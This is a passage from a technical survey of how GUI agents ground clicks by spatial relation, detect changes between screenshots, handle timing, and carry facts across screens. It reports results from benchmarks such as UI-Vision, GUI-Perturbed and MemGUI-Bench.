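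A mistake in converting the coordinates back would be more serious. About a fifth of the Claude models' answers on GUI-PRIMITIVES needed conversion, and large real screenshots are the most likely to need it, so a mistake could ruin the scores on those screenshots without affecting the scores on artificial screens. But it can't be the whole explanation. OS-Atlas also hit nothing, even though the researchers ran it themselves and no provider shrank its images without notice. Opus and GPT-5 also chose the correct candidate too reliably for their coordinates to be generally wrong.

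Every model also received the same short prompt, even those that had learned a different answer format. It told them to reply with only the pixel coordinate to click. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision replied with the top left corner of the screen, (0, 0), on 46% of items, and two models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gave no usable answer on 8 to 11% of items. Haiku scored 36% on the artificial screens with this prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain its score of zero on the real ones.

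Target size explains more. A typical real target covers 0.05% of the screenshot and a typical artificial one 1.3%, so the artificial target is about five times as wide. Across all models, accuracy was 9.2% on the largest quarter of targets and 2.2% on the smallest quarter. The largest targets are mostly artificial, however, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of being artificial. Nayak and colleagues also found that models did worse on small elements and crowded screens, while screenshot resolution made little difference.

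Jahin and Parvez argue that target size isn't the main cause because even their loose score, which accepts clicks near the target, stayed at 23% or below on real screenshots but reached 60 to 76% on artificial ones. However, the accepted circle grows with the target. It covers at least 25 times the target's area, which is about a third of the screen for a typical artificial target and just over 1% for a typical real one. Llama put nearly half its clicks in the corner and still got a loose score of 62% on the artificial screens. The loose scores are therefore not evidence that models nearly found the artificial targets and misidentified the real ones.

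Some of the questions may also have been unclear to a model that could see the whole screen. One asks for the icon farthest from the current file directory, a label in a sidebar. Both permitted answers are in that sidebar, but the models clicked in the top toolbar, which could well be farther away. The annotators saw two marked boxes and only had to say which was farther. Labelling the candidates may have helped GPT-5 partly by making clear which elements the question was about.

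### Asking for the same element in two ways

A cleaner test keeps the target the same and changes only the description. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, took 390 steps from recorded tasks on real websites and wrote two instructions for each. One named the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the other located it, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". They removed unclear instructions by hand. These are the results in percent:

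| Model | Target named | Target located by relation |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 |

The element, screenshot and answer format stayed the same, so they cannot explain losses of 27 to 56 points. The scores are also far from zero, which suggests that small desktop targets and the test's design explain much of the GUI-PRIMITIVES results on real screenshots.

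Having to find two elements instead of one can't explain most of UI-TARS's loss on relational instructions. If it finds a named element 91% of the time, it should find two about 83% of the time, but it scored only 35%. Among the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, some models misread the direction, and some named the right element but gave coordinates for another place. Others clicked any text that matched the instruction, such as the label "First Name" instead of the field below it. The researchers don't report how common each error was, so the experiment shows that the relation causes trouble but not which part of the process fails most often.

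Step-by-step reasoning can sometimes reduce this failure, at least on web pages. It reduced the loss for UI-TARS from 63 points to 49 and also helped Qwen2.5-VL, for which Jahin and Parvez found no benefit. But it made GTA1 worse, perhaps because that model had learned to answer with only coordinates.

The two studies also differ on direction. Models did better with "left of" in GUI-PRIMITIVES but with "right" in Wang and colleagues' study. The preference may depend more on the layouts in each test than on a fixed bias in the models.

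Wang and colleagues also displayed the same pages at 70% zoom. Accuracy on relational instructions fell by another five to eight points, and some clicks landed where the target had been at the original size. In those cases the models seem to have relied on where such an element usually appears rather than working out what lies above or beside it.

### UI-Vision, then and now

UI-Vision is useful for following progress because it reports results separately for three kinds of query. Basic queries give an element's name, and functional queries describe what it does, such as "Save the current document or data". Spatial queries identify an element by its position directly above, below, left or right of another. Nayak and colleagues wrote the spatial queries by looking for the nearest labelled element in each direction. UI-Vision has 1,772 basic, 1,772 functional and 1,935 spatial queries.

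The table combines their scores with later ones from *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), a report on a GUI-specialised model with eight billion parameters. All figures are point-in-box accuracy in percent.

| Model | Year | Basic | Functional | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 2025 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 14.7 |
| MAI-UI-2B | 2025 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 10.4 |
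| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 2026 | 63.2 | 55.6 | 30.9 |

POINTS-GUI-G-8B is roughly twice as accurate as the older UI-TARS-72B on both basic and spatial queries. The ratio of spatial to basic accuracy hardly changed, from 47% for the older model to 49% for the newer one. A model can also improve on basic queries without improving on spatial ones, as MAI-UI-2B did.

Much of the remaining gap could come from having to find two elements. If POINTS-GUI-G-8B finds a named element 63% of the time, it would find two about 40% of the time, not far above its spatial score of 31%. This estimate is rough, because a model may not need to locate the anchor precisely enough to click it. UI-TARS-72B scored 15%, above the 10% that the same calculation predicts. The idea that models mainly fail at finding elements therefore fits these crowded desktop screens better than the web pages in GUI-Perturbed.

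Other models from 2026 have similar overall scores. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its 30-billion-parameter model averages 54.7% on UI-Vision and scores 69.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. *GroundGUI* (2026) reports that further training raised the average of the general model Qwen3-VL-8B by 20.8 points.

*BiGrounder* (2026) describes a training method more directly relevant to spatial relations. The model learns both to find an element from a description and to describe the element at a given position. The method raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score from 26.9% to 46.6%, with the largest relative gain on spatial queries. Describing an element from its position may train a model to use what surrounds the element, although additional training on screens could account for part of the gain.

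### Does the model lose track of position?

One proposed cause is how VLMs represent positions in an image. Many models pass the image tokens to the language model in a single row, so if a screenshot is 52 patches wide, the patch directly below another comes 52 places later. The language model has to recover the two-dimensional layout from position encoding, which is extra information about each token's place in the row.

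Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether LLaVA 1.5, an early open VLM, uses the order of its image tokens. They randomly shuffled the tokens before passing them to the language model. Accuracy fell by less than three points on each of four benchmarks. On one that includes questions about spatial relations, it fell only from 56.6% to 56.3%. They compare the model's input to a bag of tokens, because the model can identify what the picture contains but makes little use of the order.

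Their explanation concerns the size of the numbers. A language model decides how much attention one token should pay to another by comparing two lists of numbers, the query q and the key k. The score is

‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d,

where ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors, φ is the angle between them and d is how many numbers each contains. Position encoding rotates the vectors, so it affects only the angle. In LLaVA, image tokens are typically 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that the model learns to turn down the very large scores that result, and that this also weakens the effect of position.

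To test this, they retrained the model with image tokens scaled to the length of text tokens. On 3,000 questions about the positions of coloured shapes, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. It reached 64.8% when they also supplied information from earlier layers of the vision encoder, which keep more local detail. The larger gain from the second change suggests that the loss of detail in the encoder matters more than token length. Even the best version answered only 41 to 51% of the questions about relative position correctly.

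The shuffling test is also less conclusive than it looks, because it shuffles the tokens after the vision encoder has processed the image. By then, each token may already contain some information about its original position. If so, the language model could still infer an element's position from the shuffled tokens.

LLaVA 1.5 is also very different from a current GUI agent. It receives 576 tokens per image, and Qi and colleagues didn't test it on screenshots. GPT-6 Astra hits nearly all the tiny targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, which a model that had lost position information could not do. Weak position signals might still make it harder to compare the positions of two elements than to find either one. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Giving models two-dimensional position encoding, or encoders trained in a different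 way, improved their results on several tests of spatial reasoning. It is not yet known whether the same changes would help a GUI agent.

### Training with a visible cursor

A different explanation is that in ordinary training, a model outputs coordinates and receives a correction or a reward, but never sees where those coordinates fall on the screen. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model called GUI-Cursor that does see where they fall.

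GUI-Cursor starts with a cursor in the middle of the screenshot. The model describes the target and its position relative to the cursor, then gives new coordinates for the cursor. The program redraws the screenshot with the cursor there, and the model either moves it again or stops. During training, the model can make at most four moves.

The reward depends mainly on where the cursor ends up. The exact centre of the target earns 2 points, a corner earns 1, and a position outside the target earns 1 minus the distance to its nearest edge, measured as a fraction of the image. The researchers subtract a penalty if the model stops outside the target, touches it and then leaves, finishes farther away than its first attempt, or returns to a point it has already tried. Without the penalty for stopping outside the target, the model soon learned to make one move and stop.

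They trained two versions, one from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. GTA1-7B also began as UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but its training rewarded single clicks without showing the result, which makes it a useful comparison. These are their UI-Vision scores in percent:

| Model | Basic | Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GUI-Cursor from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 12.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.9 | 6.6 |
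| GTA1-7B | 35.4 | 11.4 |
| GUI-Cursor from UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.4 | 14.2 |

The rise from 0.5% to 12.1% overstates what the cursor adds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does far better on ScreenSpot-Pro, so its 1.2% on basic queries is suspiciously low and may reflect a problem with its coordinates. Its basic score also rose more than its spatial score, which suggests that the training mostly improved clicking in general. GTA1 is a better comparison because its basic score is the same as that of the model with the cursor, which scores 2.8 points higher on spatial queries.

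Zhao and colleagues also ran a simple test in which they drew a red box and a black cursor on a white background and asked whether the cursor was inside the box. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well when the box was near the middle of the image and badly when it was near the edges. The image had no text or similar icons, so even this basic comparison of two positions was unreliable. GUI-Cursor did better across the whole image, although it had not been trained on this task.

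The improvement also carried over to photographs. On SpatialMQA, which tests spatial relations between two objects in a scene, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 43.4%. GUI-G²-7B, which started from the same model and was trained on single clicks, scored 38.0%.

In use, GUI-Cursor rarely needs to correct itself. On large images, it first guesses a position, then looks at a full-resolution crop around it. This cropping step alone raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 45.3% to 56.5%. After the crop, it moved the cursor more than once on only 9.4% of ScreenSpot-Pro items and 0.5% of ScreenSpot-V2 items. Most of the benefit of the visible cursor therefore seems to come during training, when the model can connect the coordinates it writes with places on the screen.

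## Telling what changed from one screen to the next

An agent can answer a question about position from a single screenshot. To tell whether its last click worked, it has to compare two, and neither shows everything the click may have changed.

A computer's state has five parts. The visible part is what the windows display. The hidden part includes the clipboard and the keyboard focus. The persistent part is files on disk and stored settings, and the process part is running programs, including background jobs. The task part is how much of the user's request has been completed. A screenshot shows the visible part and gives only occasional clues to the rest.

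Suppose an agent has to correct a date in notes.txt and save the file. Many text editors put an asterisk before the file name while there are unsaved changes, so the title bar shows "*notes.txt" before saving and "notes.txt" afterwards. On a 1920×1080 screen, an asterisk eight pixels wide and eight high covers 64 of about two million pixels. If the agent overlooks it, the two screenshots look the same, but closing the editor before saving would lose the correction. The asterisk's absence also doesn't show which folder the file was saved in.

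An agent can also mistake a change on the screen for progress on the task, for example when a clock ticks over or an advertisement reloads.

### Screenshots that come too early or too late

An agent also has to know what moment a screenshot shows. The software that runs OSWorld waits two seconds after each action before taking the next screenshot. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, the whole cycle took 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, most of which was this fixed wait. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official scripts for running different agents on OSWorld pause for anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds.

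If the agent takes a screenshot too soon after an action, the screenshot won't show the action's full effect. For example, the asterisk that marks unsaved changes may still be there because the disk is slow, and an agent that reads this as a failure will save again. Saving a text file twice is harmless, but repeating an action could do harm when the agent is submitting a payment form.

A screenshot can also go out of date while the model is choosing an action. Su and colleagues cite an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. If a dialog opens in that time, the click may land on it instead of the intended button. They call such an action stale because it was valid when the screenshot was taken but no longer is when it is carried out.

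Waiting until the screen stops changing doesn't fully solve the problem, because a page can pause halfway through loading. Su and colleagues trained a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to monitor the screen continuously. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog appears, cancel an action whose target has gone, and end the wait once the screen has settled. On 100 OSWorld tasks, it cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33%, while the success rate stayed about the same (68.0% against 66.3%). On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, or only about two tasks. *WaitLens* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that test software and keeps the original fixed wait as an upper limit.

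### Putting screenshots in order

In July 2026, researchers released a desktop test of whether models can reconstruct what happened between clean screenshots, without timing as a factor. They recorded people carrying out 50 tasks in about 15 Linux applications and extracted 3,209 possible questions. A second person checked each one, and 2,013 remained.

In 463 of the questions, the model receives three shuffled screenshots labelled A, B and C and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to mark it as unrelated. The model isn't told whether a question includes an unrelated screenshot. There are 12 possible answers: six orders if all three screenshots are related, plus two orders of the remaining pair for each of the three screenshots that could be unrelated. A random guess is right 8.3% of the time.

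In the other 1,550 questions, the model sees the screens before and after one action and has to name the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command. The score for each type is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "drag" answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of real drags that the model recognises):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives results for the eight model families at the higher of two reasoning settings, when the models were given no description of the task. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last three are F1 scores. The bottom row gives the scores from guessing randomly on the ordering questions and always answering "click" on the others.

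| Model | Order correct, no intruder | Intruder found | Intruder found and order correct | Click | Drag | Key command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8 | 91.4 | 59.0 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2 | 87.6 | 50.5 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3 | 86.7 | 44.8 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.0 | 44.8 | 23.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| MiniMax M3 | 37.4 | 83.8 | 44.8 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
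| Kimi K2.6 | 34.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Holo-3.1 | 32.1 | 13.3 | 5.7 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| GLM-4.6V | 27.9 | 81.0 | 40.0 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | 8.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The best scores at any setting were 65.1% without an intruder and 65.7% with one, both from Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers allowed up to three retries per question and kept the best result. If they retried wrong answers as well as failed requests, the scores are somewhat too high.

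Adding the task description helped models find the intruder 6.9 percentage points more often on average, but their accuracy at ordering ordinary sets of three fell by 2.2 points. This drop appeared in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It might have happened because a description suggests how the task should go, while the recordings contain detours and corrections.

Given the task description, Claude Opus 4.8 found 102 of the 105 intruders. It then put the remaining two screenshots in the right order in only 54 of those 102 cases, hardly better than chance. Gemini ordered them correctly in 69 out of 100. These models easily spot a screenshot from another piece of work, but they are much less reliable at telling which of two related screens came first.

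Some models often answered with the order in which they had received the images. Among the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, 38 to 46% repeated that order (A, B, C), and at most 5.5% reversed it. If wrong answers were random, about one in six would be A, B, C, which is close to the rate for the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Copying the input order is therefore a weakness of only a few models, and it doesn't explain why the best models still got a third of the questions wrong.

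The hardest recordings introduced new information partway through, such as a late cancellation. Gemini ordered 48% of those screenshots correctly, compared with 64% overall. Recordings that depended on hidden state, such as whether a document had been saved, were about as hard as the average. But a model could miss the hidden state and still answer correctly, because the questions ask only for the order of the screenshots, which it may be able to work out from other parts of the screen.

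### Naming the action between two screenshots

A high F1 score is easier to reach on clicks because they make up 71% of the questions. A model that always answered "click" would have a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.83 on clicks and zero on drags. Gemini's 0.76 on drags therefore represents more skill than the comparison with the 0.96 for clicks suggests.

Even so, no model recognised more than 63.4% of the drags. The second screenshot shows an action's result but not the movement that caused it. A highlighted paragraph, for instance, looks the same whether the user dragged across it or clicked three times. When models did recognise a drag, they usually placed both ends within a fifth of the screen's diagonal of their true positions, a generous margin of about 440 pixels on a 1920×1080 screen.

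Models had more trouble with the details of an action than with its type. The best model reproduced typed text exactly in 84.4% of cases, but the best score for naming the exact keys in a keyboard command was 46.4%. Keyboard shortcuts often change little on the screen, and copying with Ctrl+C may change nothing.

The human check probably made these questions easier than real steps. Reviewers cut the before-and-after pairs from 2,732 to 1,550 by removing those that were ambiguous or fitted more than one action, but agents also meet such cases in real use.

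### The same ability on web pages

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *EvoGUI*, with 3,000 questions from recorded web browsing. They asked models to put three to five screenshots in order and to name the action taken between two screenshots. In a third task, the model sees one screen and chooses which of two candidates came next. The wrong candidate may come from another recording, from the same website or application, or from later in the same recording.

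They tested 28 model configurations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them:

| Task | Guessing | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put 3 to 5 screens in order | 8.0 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 16.2 |
| Name the type of action | 33.3 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 52.2 |
| Name the action and any text or option | 15.0 | 65.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| Choose the next screen, wrong one from another recording | 50 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
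| Choose the next screen, wrong one from later in the recording | 50 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 51.7 |

In the last two rows, as with the intruders in the desktop test, models rarely confuse one task with another but have trouble telling one stage of a task from the next. When the wrong candidate came from later in the same recording, 13 of the 28 configurations scored below 50%. GPT-5-mini scored 38.7%, too far below 50% to be chance, so it seems to have favoured the later screen. An agent with that tendency could mistake a half-finished task for a finished one.

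Most of these results come from screenshots that Yang and colleagues shrank to 512 pixels on the long side, which makes small text unreadable. They repeated the test at 1,024 pixels with eight Qwen models. All eight got better at naming actions and seven got better at ordering, but they did not consistently improve at choosing between the next screen and a later one. On that task, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 46.3%. Blurred text therefore explains some of the errors in naming actions, but probably not the confusion between the next screen and later ones.

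The models did use the screenshots. When the researchers replaced every screenshot with a black image, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell to chance on ordering and on choosing the next screen. It still named the type of action correctly 43% of the time, probably because "click" is a good guess on the web too.

To combine the three tasks, Yang and colleagues measure how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score a model covers:

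gain = (score − guess) / (100 − guess).

For Gemini 3 Flash on ordering, that is (58.3 − 8.0) / 92.0, or about 55%. Its average over the three tasks was 60.4%, the highest of all. For five models with published OSWorld results, ranking by this average closely matches ranking by OSWorld success (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the researchers acknowledge that this is a very small sample.

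The desktop test gives a reason to doubt that ordering screenshots correctly is closely linked to completing tasks. Holo-3.1 completes 80.4% of the tasks in the original OSWorld but put only 32.1% of the ordinary sets of three screenshots in order. An agent working on a task has a record of what it did, so it seldom needs to work out what happened from screenshots alone.

### Training on pairs of screens

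Recordings of computer use can serve as training exercises because they store both the screens and the action that led from one to the next. Gao, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained models on pairs of screens in *UIShift*, a method they later renamed GUI-Shift. The model receives two screenshots from an Android phone, with no instruction, and has to name the action that led from the first towards the second. This task, which roboticists call inverse dynamics, requires no human-written labels.

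The model proposes several answers for each pair, and each answer earns one point for the right format and one for the right action. A click counts as right if it lands anywhere inside the correct element. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 points, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best answer gets a weight of (2 − 1) / 0.71 ≈ 1.4 and the worst gets −1.4.

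Gao and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. The model had to choose the next action, either from an instruction for that step or from the overall goal. These are the percentages of correct actions:

| Training | Instruction for the step | Overall goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 37.2 |
| 1,000 screen pairs, with rewards | 79.8 | 54.2 |
| 2,000 screen pairs, with rewards | 86.0 | 55.2 |
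| 1,000 screen pairs, by imitation | 38.9 | 20.4 |
| Written goals, with rewards | 83.8 | 55.4 |

Training the model by imitation, to reproduce the one recorded answer, made it perform much worse than it had before training. It still chose the right type of action almost every time, but only 23% of its clicks hit the target. Gao and colleagues think it had become too closely tied to the two-picture exercise to follow an instruction about a single screen.

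The gain from rewards is large, but it may have little to do with noticing changes. Training on written goals from the same collection gave almost the same result, so much of the benefit could come from practice with Android screens and the answer format. The pairs and the test also both came from AndroidControl. On ScreenSpot-V2, the score rose only from 87.9% to 90.3%. The experiment shows that pairs are a cheap substitute for written instructions, but it leaves open whether they help an agent check its own work, because none of the five benchmarks tests whether a model can tell what changed between two screens.

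*UI-Oceanus* (2026) and *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) also train models on forward dynamics, in which the model sees a screen and an action and predicts what will happen. An agent needs this prediction to notice that a click has had the wrong effect.

### Checking the last action

Some agents owe a substantial share of their failures to misjudging whether an action worked. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses GUI-Owl-32B and compares the screens before and after every action. It failed in 223 attempts at OSWorld tasks, and the researchers attribute 61 of these failures to such misjudgments. The model had misread what changed in 43 of these cases, and in the other 18 it had seen the change correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion.

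Their remedy starts with a program that compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ. The model then describes each change and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock updating. At this stage it receives only the location of the agent's click, not the purpose, so it can't simply report the intended result. It receives the purpose afterwards and then judges whether the action succeeded.

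With this procedure, average success rose by 5.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 5.0 points on a Windows benchmark, and all four models tested improved on both. Tasks took about 15% longer. The method helps an agent notice a change as small as a vanished asterisk, if the model doesn't discard it as irrelevant. It can't help when the change is in the clipboard or on the disk.

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a phone agent, VeriGUI, to state what it expects before each action and compare the next screen with that expectation. During training, wrongly reporting a success is penalized four times as heavily as wrongly reporting a failure. One test paired an unchanged screen with a history in which the agent had just acted. The larger version of VeriGUI chose a correct next action in 52.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% for UI-TARS-7B. UI-TARS-7B repeated the failed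 action in only 13.4% of cases, but the actions it tried instead were often wrong.

VeriGUI has only two verdicts, success and no change, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a failed action usually leaves the screen as it was. This is true of a click on empty space, but a click that deletes the wrong file changes the screen, and a successful copy may not change it. A slow page also looks like a failure at first.

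*EchoPath* (2026) uses finer categories, instructing the checking model to distinguish actions that succeeded, made progress, are still pending or are blocked. The model must not infer success from an assumption about keyboard focus, but it may use evidence from outside the screenshot, such as a record of a completed download. To check hidden state, an agent needs such evidence or has to bring the state into view, for example by reopening the saved file or pasting the clipboard into an empty document.

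### What still pictures leave out

Tests with stored screenshots give the model unlimited time and screens that have finished changing, which an agent at work doesn't have. The desktop test, for example, allowed one second after each drag for the screen to settle.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measures what happens when the screen changes while the model is thinking. It compares three versions of the same tasks. In the paused version, the screen stays still while the model thinks. In the replay version, the model sees the screen changing, but an answer that was right at the start still counts. In the live version, an action has to be right when it arrives. On a task with a notification that disappears after four seconds, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in the first two versions and never in the live one. It always found the right target, but it took 5.3 seconds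 to respond.

In another task, the agent had to click a balloon drifting across the screen at eight pixels per second. It answered before the deadline but missed every time because it clicked where the balloon had been. When the program replaced the coordinates with the balloon's latest position just before clicking, success rose to 100%, even though the model was no faster.

Restarting the model with a newer screenshot can cause it to fail. When a balloon moved at two pixels per second, the original click still hit it in every trial, but restarting took so long that every trial failed. Restarting succeeded in 99% of trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still.

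Chen and Wang built these tasks to expose timing errors, so their figures don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary office work. Their quick correction relied on code written for each task and could change only where the agent clicked or what it typed. When a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, the planned action was wrong, and the agent had to decide again.

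## Combining information from many screens and applications

An agent can read every screen correctly and still fail when a task depends on a fact it saw many steps earlier in another program. In one phone task, the agent has to look up the NVIDIA and Apple share prices in the Bing app, then use a calculator to work out the total value of 50 NVIDIA shares and 75 Apple shares. UI-TARS-1.5-7B found both prices, $169.92 for NVIDIA and $226.91 for Apple. It then used the right price for NVIDIA but $143.92 for Apple, so its answer of $19,290 was about $6,200 too low.

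Cross-screen synthesis, which means using facts from different screens together, takes five steps. The agent has to notice that a fact will matter, record it, keep the record while the screens change, retrieve it at the right moment and combine it with other facts. UI-TARS may have recorded the Apple price wrongly or retrieved it wrongly. The final answer would look the same in both cases, so a success rate can't show which error occurred.

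The more facts a task needs, the more likely an agent is to get at least one wrong. Suppose an agent has to list three specifications for each of three phones, and it carries each fact correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all nine right in only 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of attempts.

### What an agent carries from one screen to the next

A model's context is the information it receives at the current step. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, distinguish this from memory, the mechanism that determines what survives from earlier steps and when it returns to the context. GUI agents carry their history in five main ways:

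| What the agent carries | Examples | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns, including screenshots | UI-TARS | Anything older than the limit on turns |
| The model's own notes on each action | AppAgent, UI-Venus, GUI-Owl | Facts the model saw but didn't write down |
| A list of actions compiled by a fixed rule | SeeAct | What the screens showed |
| A summary from a separate memory module | M3A, T3A, Agent-S2 | Facts the module left out |
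| Nothing | CogAgent | Everything, including what it has already done |

In the share task, SeeAct's list of actions would include the search for NVIDIA but not the price, because reading a price isn't an action. A written note can also leave out the price. If the note says only "Found the Apple share price", the agent won't have the number it needs when it opens the calculator. Writing "Apple is at $226.91" solves the problem in a few tokens.

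A memory module is usually a second call to a language model, which reads the latest step and updates a running summary. This leaves the main model to choose the next action, but it adds another step at which facts can be lost or changed. If the module miscopies a price and the agent has discarded the screenshot, the agent can check the price only by returning to the original page.

Full screenshots keep the most information, including colours and positions that nobody thought to describe. But the model receives all of them again at every step. At 1,500 tokens per screenshot, it must process about 1.2 million tokens over forty steps, unless the provider can reuse earlier computation. Even strong models often put related screenshots in the wrong order, so keeping them doesn't guarantee that the model will use them well.

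### Testing memory on phones

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 128 tasks in 26 Android apps. Of these tasks, 115 require remembering something from an earlier screen, and the other 13 are ordinary tasks for comparison, such as changing a setting. In total, 100 tasks involve more than one app. In one task, the agent uses four apps to find an apartment near Google's headquarters, look up the headquarters' address, get the travel time from a transit app and write the rent and travel time in a note.

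Many of the instructions specify what to remember, such as a product's price and star rating. The benchmark therefore tests keeping and using facts more than noticing which ones will matter.

Besides success, Liu and colleagues measure the information retention rate, the share of the required facts that the agent recalls and uses correctly:

retention = (facts correctly recalled and used / facts required) × 100%.

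The benchmark's retention rate is the share of the required information that an agent reproduces, averaged over the 115 memory tasks. An agent that needs three news headlines and reproduces two scores 67%, although it fails the task. A successful task counts as 100%. The name is slightly misleading, because an agent that never reaches the news app scores 0%, the same as one that reads all three headlines and forgets them.

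The table gives results for nine of the agents, in percent. "Three attempts" is the share of tasks that the agent completed within three tries.

| Agent | How it carries history | One attempt | Three attempts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | Memory module | 32.8 | 47.7 | 39.3 |
| Agent-S2 | Memory module, lessons from past attempts | 27.3 | 49.2 | 39.5 |
| T3A | Memory module | 22.7 | 42.2 | 29.6 |
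| GUI-Owl-7B | Own notes | 6.2 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| UI-Venus-7B | Own notes | 5.5 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Last five turns, own notes | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | Memory module | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| SeeAct | List of actions | 2.3 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| CogAgent | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The three best agents all have a memory module, but they also run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model than the seven-billion-parameter ones in the middle of the table. M3A and T3A also receive a text description of the interface, so they don't have to read prices from pixels. A memory module is not enough on its own, since Mobile-Agent-V2 has one and also runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro but completed only four tasks.

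Since successes count as 100% retention, the average retention rates imply that M3A used only about 15% of the required facts in the memory tasks it failed, and Agent-S2 about 20%. Most failures therefore involved more than forgetting one headline out of three.

A model-based judge marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Liu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 256 attempts. The judge passed 80% of the real successes, and 82.5% of the attempts it passed were real successes. The missed successes and false passes nearly cancel out in the total number of successes, but they make the verdict on any single attempt less reliable.

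### How much of the drop is due to memory

The same agents do much better on AndroidWorld, an older benchmark of 116 phone tasks, only six of which depend on memory. Agent-S2 drops from 54.3% on AndroidWorld to 27.3% on MemGUI-Bench, UI-Venus-7B from 49.1% to 5.5%, and GUI-Owl-7B from 66.4% to 6.2%. Liu and colleagues take these drops as evidence of serious memory deficits that ordinary benchmarks do not reveal.

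They also report that moving information between apps is the main bottleneck. Between one-app and four-app tasks, success rates fell by 16 percentage points for M3A, 40 for Agent-S2 and 43 for T3A. But there are only ten four-app tasks, so each accounts for ten points of the success rate. The one-app group also contains all 13 ordinary tasks, which are short and need no memory.

A fairer comparison separates those 13 tasks from the rest. The figures below are calculated from the published success rates and the ratio Liu and colleagues report between success on memory tasks and success on ordinary ones. The bottom row gives the average number of steps a person needed.

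| | Ordinary tasks, one app (13) | Memory tasks, one app (15) | Memory tasks, several apps (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 69% | 27% | 29% |
| Agent-S2 | 54% | 47% | 21% |
| T3A | 62% | 27% | 17% |
| Steps for a person | 10 | 22 | 42 |

Crossing between apps seems to hurt some agents but not all. M3A did no worse on memory tasks that crossed from one app to another, even though those tasks are nearly twice as long, while Agent-S2 did much worse. T3A's difference could be chance, because the middle column covers only 15 tasks and a single success changes a score by about seven points.

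The memory tasks are also about four times as long as the ordinary ones, and length alone could produce a gap of this size. If M3A succeeds 69% of the time over 10 steps and each step has the same independent risk of failure, it should succeed about 24% of the time over 39 steps, the average for memory tasks. It actually succeeded 29% of the time. For Agent-S2, the same calculation predicts 9%, and the actual rate was 24%. This is a rough model based on 13 ordinary tasks, but it shows that the drop on MemGUI-Bench can't all be attributed to forgetting.

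### Removing memory and adding more

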